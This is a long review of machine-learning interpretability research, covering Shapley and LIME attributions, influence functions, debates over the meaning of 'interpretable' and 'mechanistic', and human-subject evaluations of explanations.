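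Their theorem covers any method whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and an average output, and which treats each feature separately when the model does. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem shows that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no test based on such scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing on either question.

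The main idea of the proof can be seen with a single feature. In that case, the score must equal the prediction for this applicant minus the average prediction. Changing the model's curve only for applicants very different from her can change the average, and therefore her score, without changing the model's behaviour near her. A suitable change can give her any score, whether the curve near her is rising, falling or flat.

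A theorem about the worst case might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and compared the scores with how the networks behaved when a feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the output at the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

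The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs to find out. This works, but it can take a lot of computation. For ten pixels where a watermark might be, and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, the paper calculates that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases in which the watermark mattered, with no false alarms. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and SHAP scores still correctly describe how a prediction differs from the average.

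Most recently, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature without ties. They checked the four-line proof with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose income and debt ratio carry much the same information. Then there are two equally good models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't resolve the conflict with a tie.

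Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. Retraining with a different random seed reversed the order of two interchangeable features up to half the time. They suggest averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties, which brings the reversals below 1%. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to know what matters in the data. But a bank usually uses one particular model to refuse an applicant, and an average over 25 others doesn't explain what that model did.

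### Influence functions

Pang Wei Koh had worked with Percy Liang, a speaker at the New York workshop, on a different way of explaining a prediction, which was to find the training examples responsible for it. The direct approach is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, then repeat this for every other example. With 50,000 examples, that means retraining the model 50,000 times. Koh and Liang (2017) instead adapted a shortcut that statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Their paper, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, was in the main ICML programme that year.

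The shortcut estimates what a tiny change in an example's weight would do and scales it up to a full removal:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Δ is the change in the model's error on a test case after removing training example *z*, and *n* is the number of training examples. Each ∇*L* is a gradient, a list of how much the error on that example would change with a small change to each of the model's weights. *H* describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained weights, and so how much changing the weights would raise that error. If Δ is positive, *z* was helping the model with this test case, and if Δ is negative, *z* was hurting it.

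To see how accurate the estimate is, suppose a model predicts the same price for every house, the average of ten training prices, which is $300,000. One of the ten houses cost $500,000. By the same reasoning, the estimated drop in the prediction from removing that house is a tenth of the $200,000 gap, or $20,000. The true drop is about $22,200. With a thousand houses, the two figures would be almost equal.

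Koh and Liang compared the method's predictions with the results of retraining the model. For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. The correlation was 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training, even though this breaks the method's assumptions.

Their most instructive experiment was about hospital readmission again. They had records of 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned. Three of the remaining four had, so the model learned to expect children to come back and got many of them wrong in the test. The model was a logistic regression, which is transparent, but its weights alone did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child.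 Influence functions picked out the four children, each of whom had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

Koh and Liang also flipped the labels on a tenth of the emails in a spam dataset. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking emails at random or starting with the largest errors. An attacker can also use the method. When a model was trained to tell dogs from fish, changing one of its 1,800 training images, too slightly for anyone to see, reversed its prediction on a chosen test image 57% of the time.

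The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error and that the error curves upwards in every direction from there. Large neural networks usually violate both assumptions. The formula also handles one example at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of similar examples. Koh and Liang left the effect of groups, such as all the patients from one hospital, as an open question.

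Researchers have since scaled the method up to large language models, with cruder approximations of *H*. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still finds the right examples. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about two named things. When only the model trained on the full text got a question right, the removed sentences were presumably the reason, so influence functions ought to find them.

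The results varied widely by property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a simple keyword search found them every time. For facts, the figure was 35% on one body of text and 26% on Wikipedia. When the question was about the capital of France, for example, the top sentences usually mentioned Paris or France but not both.

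Some of these misses may be less serious than they look. A model might learn about "himself" partly from sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", and Sindlinger and colleagues found that many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant in this way. Facts are also hard to trace to particular sentences. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy on those facts by less than four percentage points, so the models evidently learned many of the answers elsewhere. The models were also small and trained on at most 5.6 billion words and word fragments, so larger ones may behave differently.

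*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers actually removed or reweighted a language model's training data. This weak correspondence matters more now that people have proposed using such estimates to pay writers whose work helped train a model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim.

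## Is there one thing that "interpretable" means?

Additive models, LIME, Shapley values and influence functions give users very different information, yet researchers presented all four as ways to make models interpretable. At the New York workshop, Lipton asked whether the word meant anything in particular. Papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. He argued that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or there was no agreed definition and many of these claims only sounded scientific. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that people were using the word for several different ideas.

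### The 2015 essay

Lipton had first made the argument in 2015, as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, published on KDnuggets. He disputed the popular belief that people can understand logistic regression but not neural networks. His web search for "neural network black box" returned 2.41 million results. A search for "logistic regression black box" returned 600,000, most of which mentioned logistic regression only as the readable alternative.

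His example was a logistic regression that predicts diabetes from thousands of facts about a patient. If the model used only a few facts, a program could turn the largest weights into a sentence about the patient's sugar intake and body mass. If it used a million, as can happen in genetics, the evidence may be spread across so many of them that no short sentence describes it fairly.

The weights can also mislead people about diabetes itself. If the model's inputs include blood glucose, which predicts diabetes much better than sugar intake does, training will shift the weight to blood glucose. Sugar intake may then even get a negative weight, though one would expect a positive one. A large weight isn't always informative either, since the feature might have the same value for 95% of patients.

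Lipton noticed that requests for interpretability came mostly from people who had to use the models, not from machine-learning researchers. He wrote about those people again in a 2017 symposium paper, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* In the 2016 paper, he started by considering what they might want.

### Five things people want

The usual tests of a model compare its predictions with the right answers. Someone who also asks for an interpretation presumably wants something these tests don't measure. For example, an employer that uses an algorithm to choose staff wants the algorithm's decisions to be ethical and legal as well as profitable, but can't easily write ethics into the formula that training minimises. Lipton found five such goals in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness.

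Trust is the vaguest of them. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, test results should be enough and nobody needs to understand the model. It could also mean feeling at ease with something familiar, whether or not the familiarity does any good. Or it could mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that fails only where they also fail, but someone should keep checking a model that fails on cases people find easy.

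People who want causality hope that a model will suggest what causes what, as a simple regression might link thalidomide to birth defects. The model has only found an association, so scientists still have to test whether it is causal.

Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton cited Caruana's asthma patients and added cases where people change the conditions on purpose. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, which FICO's models use, by asking for a higher credit limit without spending more. Their scores rise even though they are no better able to repay a loan. Rudin later argued that such gaming usually points to a badly designed score, because raising a good one would require becoming a better borrower.

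Lipton explained informativeness with the example of a student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could simply name a conference, but then she couldn't combine his knowledge with her own. Similarly, a model may help a doctor more by showing her comparable past cases than by giving only a diagnosis, even if she learns nothing about how the model works.

The final reason for wanting interpretable models is fairness. Accuracy figures cannot show, for instance, whether predictions of reoffending discriminate by race. New European Union rules proposed a right to an explanation and a right to contest automated decisions. Lipton inferred that a useful explanation must make claims that can be tested, and that there must be a way to change the decision if those claims are proved false. He found little published work on interpretability that addressed this.

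An explanation can meet one of these goals but not another. For instance, a list of similar cases may be informative, but it doesn't give a refused applicant any reasoning to contest.

### Kinds of transparency and kinds of explanation

Lipton then turned to the models. He treated transparency and post hoc explanation separately, and divided transparency into three kinds.

A model has *simulatability* if a person could work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective. He also pointed out that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can be very different. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 endpoints contains 1,023 questions, but any one patient answers only ten of them, so a doctor can easily follow a single prediction without being able to take in the whole tree.

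*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In a decision tree, for example, a node might test whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is above 150. This requirement rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. Lipton warned that even a weight with an obvious meaning can be fragile. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also identify people who are old, very young or immunodeficient.

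*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks had no such guarantee. Such a guarantee helps an engineer who has to retrain a model automatically, but a patient or a defendant is unlikely to care about it. Lipton had already said in the KDnuggets essay that people outside machine learning usually mean something else by interpretability.

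Human brains have none of the three properties. When people call doctors interpretable because they can explain their decisions, they are relying on post hoc explanations, which may come from a different process than the one that produced the decisions.

Lipton listed four common kinds of post hoc explanation:

- **Text.** In one system, a program learned to play a game and a second program described its strategy in words. The second program had learned to imitate the explanations of human players, so it could sound right without describing what the first one was doing.
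- **Visualisation.** Google engineers altered photographs to excite chosen parts of an image network, and dog faces appeared all over them, probably because the network had trained on so many pictures of animals.
- **Local explanation.** A saliency map highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. LIME also belongs here. Lipton warned that moving by a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.
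- **Examples.** A program can report which past cases the network represents most similarly, such as other tumours that look like this one to the model.

### A linear model against a network

Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. He argued that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, and that this processing destroys the meaning of the weights. As evidence, he cited *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016).

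They had records of 10,401 stays in the intensive care unit of a Los Angeles children's hospital, with 13 measurements such as heart rate and blood glucose. They used an LSTM to predict which of 128 diagnoses each child had. An LSTM is a neural network that reads the hours of a stay in order and retains information from earlier hours. The AUC figures below pool all the diagnoses.

| | Logistic regression | LSTM network |
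|---|---|---|
| Inputs for the best result | 1,040 engineered features per stay | 13 values per hour, plus 13 flags for missing values |
| Weights | 1,040 per diagnosis | More than 200,000, mostly shared between diagnoses |
| AUC on those inputs | 0.847 | 0.873 |
| Best AUC on lightly processed inputs | 0.824 | 0.873 |

Neither model is simulatable in practice, but the linear one comes much closer. At ten seconds per multiplication, a doctor could check one of the linear model's diagnoses in about three hours. The network does over 200,000 multiplications for each hour of the stay, so even for a twelve-hour stay, the shortest in the data, she would need more than nine months of nonstop work.

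Lipton has a point about decomposability. The researchers turned each measurement into 80 features. For each of four stretches of the stay, they computed twelve summaries of the values, such as the median and the slope, and eight facts about when staff had taken the measurement. The summaries include the first value, the last value and the difference between them.

Suppose that a rise in heart rate is all that matters for some diagnosis. Training penalised large weights, and if the three features are on the same scale, the cheapest way to express the rise is to spread it among them:

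$$\text{last} - \text{first} = -\tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{first} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{last} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,(\text{last} - \text{first})$$

A doctor examining the weights one at a time would see that a high first reading lowers the risk and a high last reading raises it, and might look for a medical reason for each. With 80 overlapping features per measurement, there will be many such weights.

The network's inputs are easier to understand, since each is a measurement at a particular hour or a flag that it is missing. But its weights and memory cells have no obvious meaning, so it isn't decomposable either. Lipton's argument also leaves out an advantage of the linear model. Unlike the network, the linear model only adds up its terms, so a doctor can total all 80 heart-rate terms and learn exactly how much heart rate contributed to this patient's score.

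It is also easier to remove an unwanted pattern from the linear model. A network that saw only the flags for missing values, and no measurements at all, reached an AUC of 0.841, so the tests that staff chose to run revealed a lot about the diagnosis. Lipton and colleagues warned that a model which relies on this could fail once it starts to influence which tests doctors order. A hospital could retrain the logistic regression without the 416 features about missing values, and the AUC would fall only from 0.847 to 0.840. Taking the flags away from the network may not be enough. The researchers had filled the gaps with zeros, and the network could learn that a heart rate of exactly zero means nobody measured it. (Some information about treatment can leak into either model through the measurements themselves.)

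Lipton was right that linear models are not in every sense more interpretable, but this case supports him less than he suggested. The linear model is better on simulatability and algorithmic transparency, which he conceded, and neither model is decomposable. His argument is stronger for the million-feature models in his 2015 essay.

A later experiment also gave some support to both sides. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a study in which people recruited online worked through small models by hand and predicted what would happen if an input changed. Participants had an easier time with logistic regressions and decision trees than with neural networks, but they became slower and less accurate as the number of operations grew. This fits Lipton's view that a model's size matters as well as its type.

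### Plausible explanations, and Rudin's reply

Lipton was also suspicious of post hoc explanations. If developers adjust explanations until users are satisfied, the results may be plausible but misleading, even if nobody intended to deceive. As an example of people already giving such explanations, he mentioned college admissions, where officials may attribute a decision to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" and so disguise racial or gender discrimination.

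Rudin shared this suspicion and illustrated it with COMPAS, a secret system that American courts use. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. Their model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, so they accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objected that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and might not depend on race except through facts that correlate with it. A model can imitate another's outputs while using different features, so the imitation is poor evidence of how the original works. She suggested calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

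She also printed two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two maps looked almost the same. A user who saw only the husky map might think the network had a sensible reason for its answer.

Lipton concluded from these problems that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition, and that people should be careful about giving up accuracy for transparency. Rudin agreed that no all-purpose definition exists, but concluded that people in each field can decide what makes a model useful to them and build that in as a constraint. For tables of data, this often means a short model, because people can handle only about seven things at once. In physics it might mean a model that obeys a known law, and in lending, one whose output never falls when a certain input rises.

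This is the best reply to Lipton's argument about linear models, because nobody has to build one with a thousand overlapping features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the short rule list that Rudin printed was about as accurate on the Florida data. A long form is also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

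Rudin denied that short models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading their models and correcting the data problems they noticed, and the most accurate models they found were short. Lipton's comparison excluded this kind of improvement because all the models had to use the same fixed dataset.

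Rudin's argument works best where the data already consists of meaningful facts, as in lending and criminal justice, and is weaker for raw signals. In the intensive-care study, the network still outperformed the linear model by 0.026 after the researchers had engineered over a thousand features for the linear model, though they did not try to build a short model. Rudin acknowledged that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and that finding the best short model can be very hard computationally. She also accepted a spectrum of interpretability that includes models with only light constraints. Such a model could be partly interpretable by her standard and still fail all of Lipton's tests for transparency.

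### Knowing it when you see it

Doshi-Velez and Kim were trying to replace intuition with something testable. At the 2017 symposium, Offert, a media arts researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the intuition itself in *"I know it when I see it"* (2017). Offert argued that people need to see a model to grasp it intuitively, and that making it visible already involves interpretation.

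Neural networks work with lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, while people can picture at most three dimensions, so a picture of those numbers has to leave a lot out. Images generated to activate a particular neuron as strongly as possible have another problem. They usually look like noise, so researchers add a rule that favours natural-looking images. The result mixes what the neuron responds to with what the researchers expect a picture to look like.

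Offert's example was Yahoo's network for separating pornography from images that are safe to view at work. The programmer Gabriel Goh generated the images that the network scored as least pornographic, and got hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Pornography has no natural opposite, and a picture of a kitchen would be just as safe as a landscape. Goh guessed that Yahoo had used landscapes as its safe examples in training. People outside Yahoo couldn't easily check this, because the company had released the model without the data.

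Offert called an idea like "not pornography" a non-concept, because people can describe it only by what it is not. He thought networks' internal states were generally like this, and recommended showing many images instead of one for each state. He gave only one detailed example and no experiment, so his general claim is speculative. But it raises a serious problem for decomposability, which assumes that the parts of a model have meanings people can recognise.

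Later research supports part of his argument. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Much of the research it reviews is a search for better units of analysis than neurons.

### The same argument about "mechanistic"

The name of that field has caused a similar dispute. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by researchers at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal computations from saliency maps, which many researchers had stopped trusting. Within four years, Saphra and Wiegreffe could identify four meanings:

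1. Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
2. Any research that describes a network's internals.
3. Any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. Any research on the interpretability of AI, and of language models in particular.

The last two meanings are about groups of researchers. Language researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since at least 2016 and had a popular workshop by 2018. Around 2021, a new group entered the subject from computer vision and from outside machine learning, often because its members feared that language models threatened human survival. They published mostly on blogs and forums. Each group missed much of the other's work, and language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. Later, many language researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label because it attracted students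 and funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote one researcher's suspicion that the word marked "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

Others have tried to give the term a technical meaning. Sharkey and colleagues reserve it for work on the mechanisms that let a network generalise to cases it did not see in training. They distinguish this from building readable models and from explaining single decisions. None of the four methods from the 2016 and 2017 meetings is mechanistic under their scheme.

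In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions for an explanation, which the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. The explanation must be about the network itself rather than the wider system, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace a step-by-step chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require researchers to examine a model's internals and to intervene on them to support a causal claim.

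Probing, a common technique, shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose a researcher records a language model's internal numbers while it processes thousands of sentences, then trains a small classifier to tell from those numbers whether each sentence is in the past tense. If the classifier succeeds, the model contains information about tense, but it might not use that information. The table applies each definition to a plain probe like this one and to LIME, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

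| Meaning of "mechanistic" | Plain probe | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Finds causal mechanisms inside the network (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 1) | No | No |
| Describes internals (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2) | Yes | No |
| Comes from the mechanistic community (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 3) | Depends on who did it | Depends on who did it |
| Any interpretability research (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 4) | Yes | Yes |
| Studies mechanisms of generalisation (Sharkey and colleagues) | Yes | No |
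| Meets four conditions (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | No | No |
| Intervenes on internals (Barez and colleagues) | No | No |

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also notes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although probing is much older than the label. Barez and colleagues would accept the tense probe if the researcher also changed the numbers it had identified and showed that the model's behaviour changed as a result. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines the term more narrowly still. It divides the work into finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour and then interpreting that part, and applies the term only to the second step.

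Even a successful intervention may not reveal a mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the problem with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after scientists permanently destroy the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits, so it did not show what the region itself does. Language models can compensate for damage similarly. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to show separately that information is present, that the model uses it, what a component does with it, and how the components work together.

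### Has anyone agreed on a definition?

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of "interpretable." *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that people in mechanistic interpretability still share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. They also disagree about their aims, with some hoping for a full theory of how networks work and others mainly wanting interventions that help in particular cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls for philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts.

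The meaning of "interpretability" is unsettled. Seven of the 15 people from industry and universities interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) treated it as interchangeable with "explainability", while the others distinguished the two. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on explanations needs better foundations, found no consensus even on what an explanation is. The 34 responses to its survey named 40 methods in six classes.

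Some theorists think mathematics can settle what "interpretable" means. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls current research ill-posed because it lacks an agreed definition. It proposes one, but directly checking whether a model meets it would be intractable. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues against the view that no universal mathematical definition will exist. It proposes deriving the properties people care about from a few formal principles, but concedes that researchers have not yet agreed on a formal meaning for "simple" and some other terms.

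*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) starts from Rudin's version of the training problem, which is to minimise a model's errors while requiring it to be interpretable to a particular person or group, *h*. It proposes its own theory and describes the formal conditions for "interpretable" as an open question. The dependence on *h* seems likely to remain a difficulty, because even a definition that everyone accepted would give different answers for different people.

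In the meantime, *Position* recommends that researchers who propose a method state the concrete problem it is meant to solve. Lipton gave much the same advice in New York ten years earlier, and added that researchers should show evidence that the method solves the problem.

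## How can one tell whether a model is interpretable?

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim tried to work out what such evidence should look like. Doshi-Velez presented an early version of their answer at the Barcelona workshop in December 2016. In the abstract NIPS printed, she compared asking for interpretability with asking for "good predictions", a reasonable request but too vague to test. A hospital that wants good predictions has to decide whether it cares more about average accuracy or about missing as few sick patients as possible, and each goal has its own measure. She wanted researchers to break interpretability down in the same way.

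### A definition, and a reason for wanting explanations

Two months later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They took most of this wording from a dictionary and added "to a human". They acknowledged that nobody had a formal definition of an explanation, so their definition mostly shifts the difficulty to defining "explanation". But it does imply that a model is interpretable *to* somebody, and that its interpretability must eventually be tested on people.

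Few researchers tested whether their models were interpretable. Some found that a model was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a whole class of models, such as rule lists, interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model in the class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that both groups were relying on "you'll know it when you see it". This is fine as a first check, but it can't settle whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, or whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples. In her slides for a tutorial at ICML 2017, Kim admitted that she had made such claims about interpretability in her own papers.

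Doshi-Velez and Kim also argued that many systems don't need to provide explanations, such as machines that sort letters by postal code and collision-avoidance systems on aircraft. This may be because mistakes have minor consequences, or because engineers have tested the system so thoroughly that people trust it. Explanations become necessary when the problem is *incomplete*, meaning that the people who defined it could not write down everything they wanted. For example, a clinical system might choose drugs that control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking them.

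Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An operator who is unsure where a missile is can quantify that uncertainty and include it in calculations, but nobody can do this for a requirement they forgot to state. More data won't help either, because training only improves performance on the stated objective.

Safety was one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's main examples. Engineers can check a self-driving car for specific problems, such as sensor readings that would make it leave the road by 10 cm. But they can't list every situation in which it might fail in city driving, let alone test them all, so it would help to know whether the car's reasons for its decisions are sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work by Varshney when they introduced safety as a goal. In the tutorial, Kim used the asthma rule as her safety example and warned that interpretability can expose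 safety problems but is not the same as safety.

Someone still has to read the explanation and notice the problem. Kim also pointed out that once researchers have formalised a goal such as privacy, they may no longer need interpretability to check it.

### Three ways to test a triage tree

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of interpretability into three levels. A hypothetical decision tree for a hospital's emergency department can show how they differ. The tree uses the answers to up to three yes-or-no questions about a patient, such as whether the oxygen level is low, to recommend either immediate treatment or a seat in the waiting room. Such a tree has at most seven questions in total and eight endpoints.

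| Level | Who takes part | A test of the triage tree | Still unknown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Count the questions and measure the tree's accuracy at that size | Whether people find seven questions easier than fifteen |
| Human-grounded | People recruited online | Show them the tree and an invented patient, and ask what the tree will recommend or what would change its recommendation | Whether this helps a nurse on a busy night |
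| Application-grounded | Triage nurses | Give some nurses the tree and others only its recommendations, then compare how many seriously ill patients each group catches | Whether the result holds at another hospital |

The functionally grounded test costs little to run, and an algorithm can optimise for it directly. Using tree size as the measure makes sense if earlier experiments have shown that people cope better with smaller decision trees. Otherwise the researcher is assuming that they do. In the tutorial, Kim asked whether a model with five features would really save more patients than one with ten.

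She also tried a human-grounded test on her audience. She showed them decision trees, the first with three questions and the last with more than twenty, and a short description (ICML, 2017, Australia, kangaroo, sunny). She asked them to clap, stomp or signal left or right as soon as they knew a tree's output. Then she asked whether anyone could explain the last tree's overall logic or guess which feature mattered most. As Lipton had pointed out, a person can follow one path through a large tree without understanding the whole, so the same model can pass one human-grounded test and fail another.

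The application-grounded test gives the most convincing evidence, but it is expensive and its results are hard to compare between studies. In the triage example, the nurses who get only the recommendations are essential because, without them, a good result might be due to the tree's accuracy rather than its readability. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommended a comparison with explanations written by people, such as an experienced nurse's reasons for her own decisions.

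Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to connect the three levels with a large table. Each row would be a real task, each column a method, and each cell would record how well the method worked, for instance how much a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. An algorithm like those that recommend films could then look for hidden factors that make a method suit a task, such as how much time or expertise the user has. Researchers could study those factors in cheaper experiments. But every cell needs its own experiment in a real application, and they conceded that this would be costly.

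In the meantime, they asked researchers to match their tests to their claims. Researchers who claim only to have found a better algorithm for fitting small trees don't need human participants, but those who claim to help doctors should run an experiment with doctors, or at least a closely related one with other people.

### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four human-grounded experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Hanna Wallach, one of the researchers, had spoken at the first WHI. The team had presented the work as a poster in Long Beach, although NIPS's *Poster spotlights* (2017) lists it under a workshop on safety-critical environments, not the symposium.

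Participants used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

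The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of twelve apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, as supporters of simple models would expect. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people with the eight-feature black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed the predictions no more closely. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

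The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the model err. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people with a black box. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates of ordinary apartments' prices.

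In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards its prediction, a measure called weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

*u₁* is the person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u₂* is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 scores 0.5. People gave the simple, visible model no more weight than the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its predictions for the unusual apartments.

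The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that pricing it first had made them look at it properly. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

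The participants were members of the public using one linear model, and trained nurses might behave differently. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who relies on a single human-grounded test. In a standard test, people guess a model's output, but a presentation that helped people guess the output also made them worse at catching a serious error. Nurses who can predict the triage tree's output perfectly might still overlook a patient it doesn't suit.

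The experiments also provide some support for transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trap by reading the model, because the large weight on bathrooms showed where it would fail. The weights were therefore useful to people who had time to study the model before anyone used it, and Caruana and colleagues used their graphs in the same way.

### Do networks look where people look?

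Another way to involve people is to check whether a model works the way they do. At the first WHI, *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) studied neural networks that answer questions about photographs, such as which game is being played. These networks use attention, a set of numbers that determines how much each region of the photograph counts towards the answer.

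The researchers showed blurred photographs to about 800 online workers, who rubbed them with the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed to answer questions. The workers earned more by finishing quickly, so they had a reason to sharpen as little as possible. To check that the workers had sharpened enough, the researchers had a second group answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. In the best version of the task, this group got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the original photographs.

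Das and colleagues then divided each of 1,374 pictures into a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the squares by attention and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Compared with the human maps | Correlation | Correlation without centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |
| Model of where people look when there is no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
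| A fixed patch in the centre | 0.458 | – |
| Best question-answering network | 0.264 | 0.114 |

The fixed patch agreed with people much better than any network did, because the things people ask about are often in the middle of the picture. The last column leaves out the human maps that correlated positively with the patch. On the remaining maps, the best network agreed with people more than the model that ignores the question did, but its agreement was still weak.

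This finding is useful, but it doesn't establish how interpretable the networks are. A network could get the right answer from a region people ignore, and a map highlighting that region would be accurate even though it looked odd. Das and colleagues suggested using the human maps to evaluate and train networks' attention. Training would probably make the networks' maps look more sensible, but someone would still have to check that the highlighted regions determined the answer.

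### Herman's objection

At the Long Beach symposium, Bernease Herman of the University of Washington raised a general objection to scoring explanations by people's reactions. Her paper, *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), calls an explanation *descriptive* if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and *persuasive* if it gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the reader. People tend to trust models that match their expectations, so scoring explanations this way may reward agreement with the reader's beliefs, including false ones.

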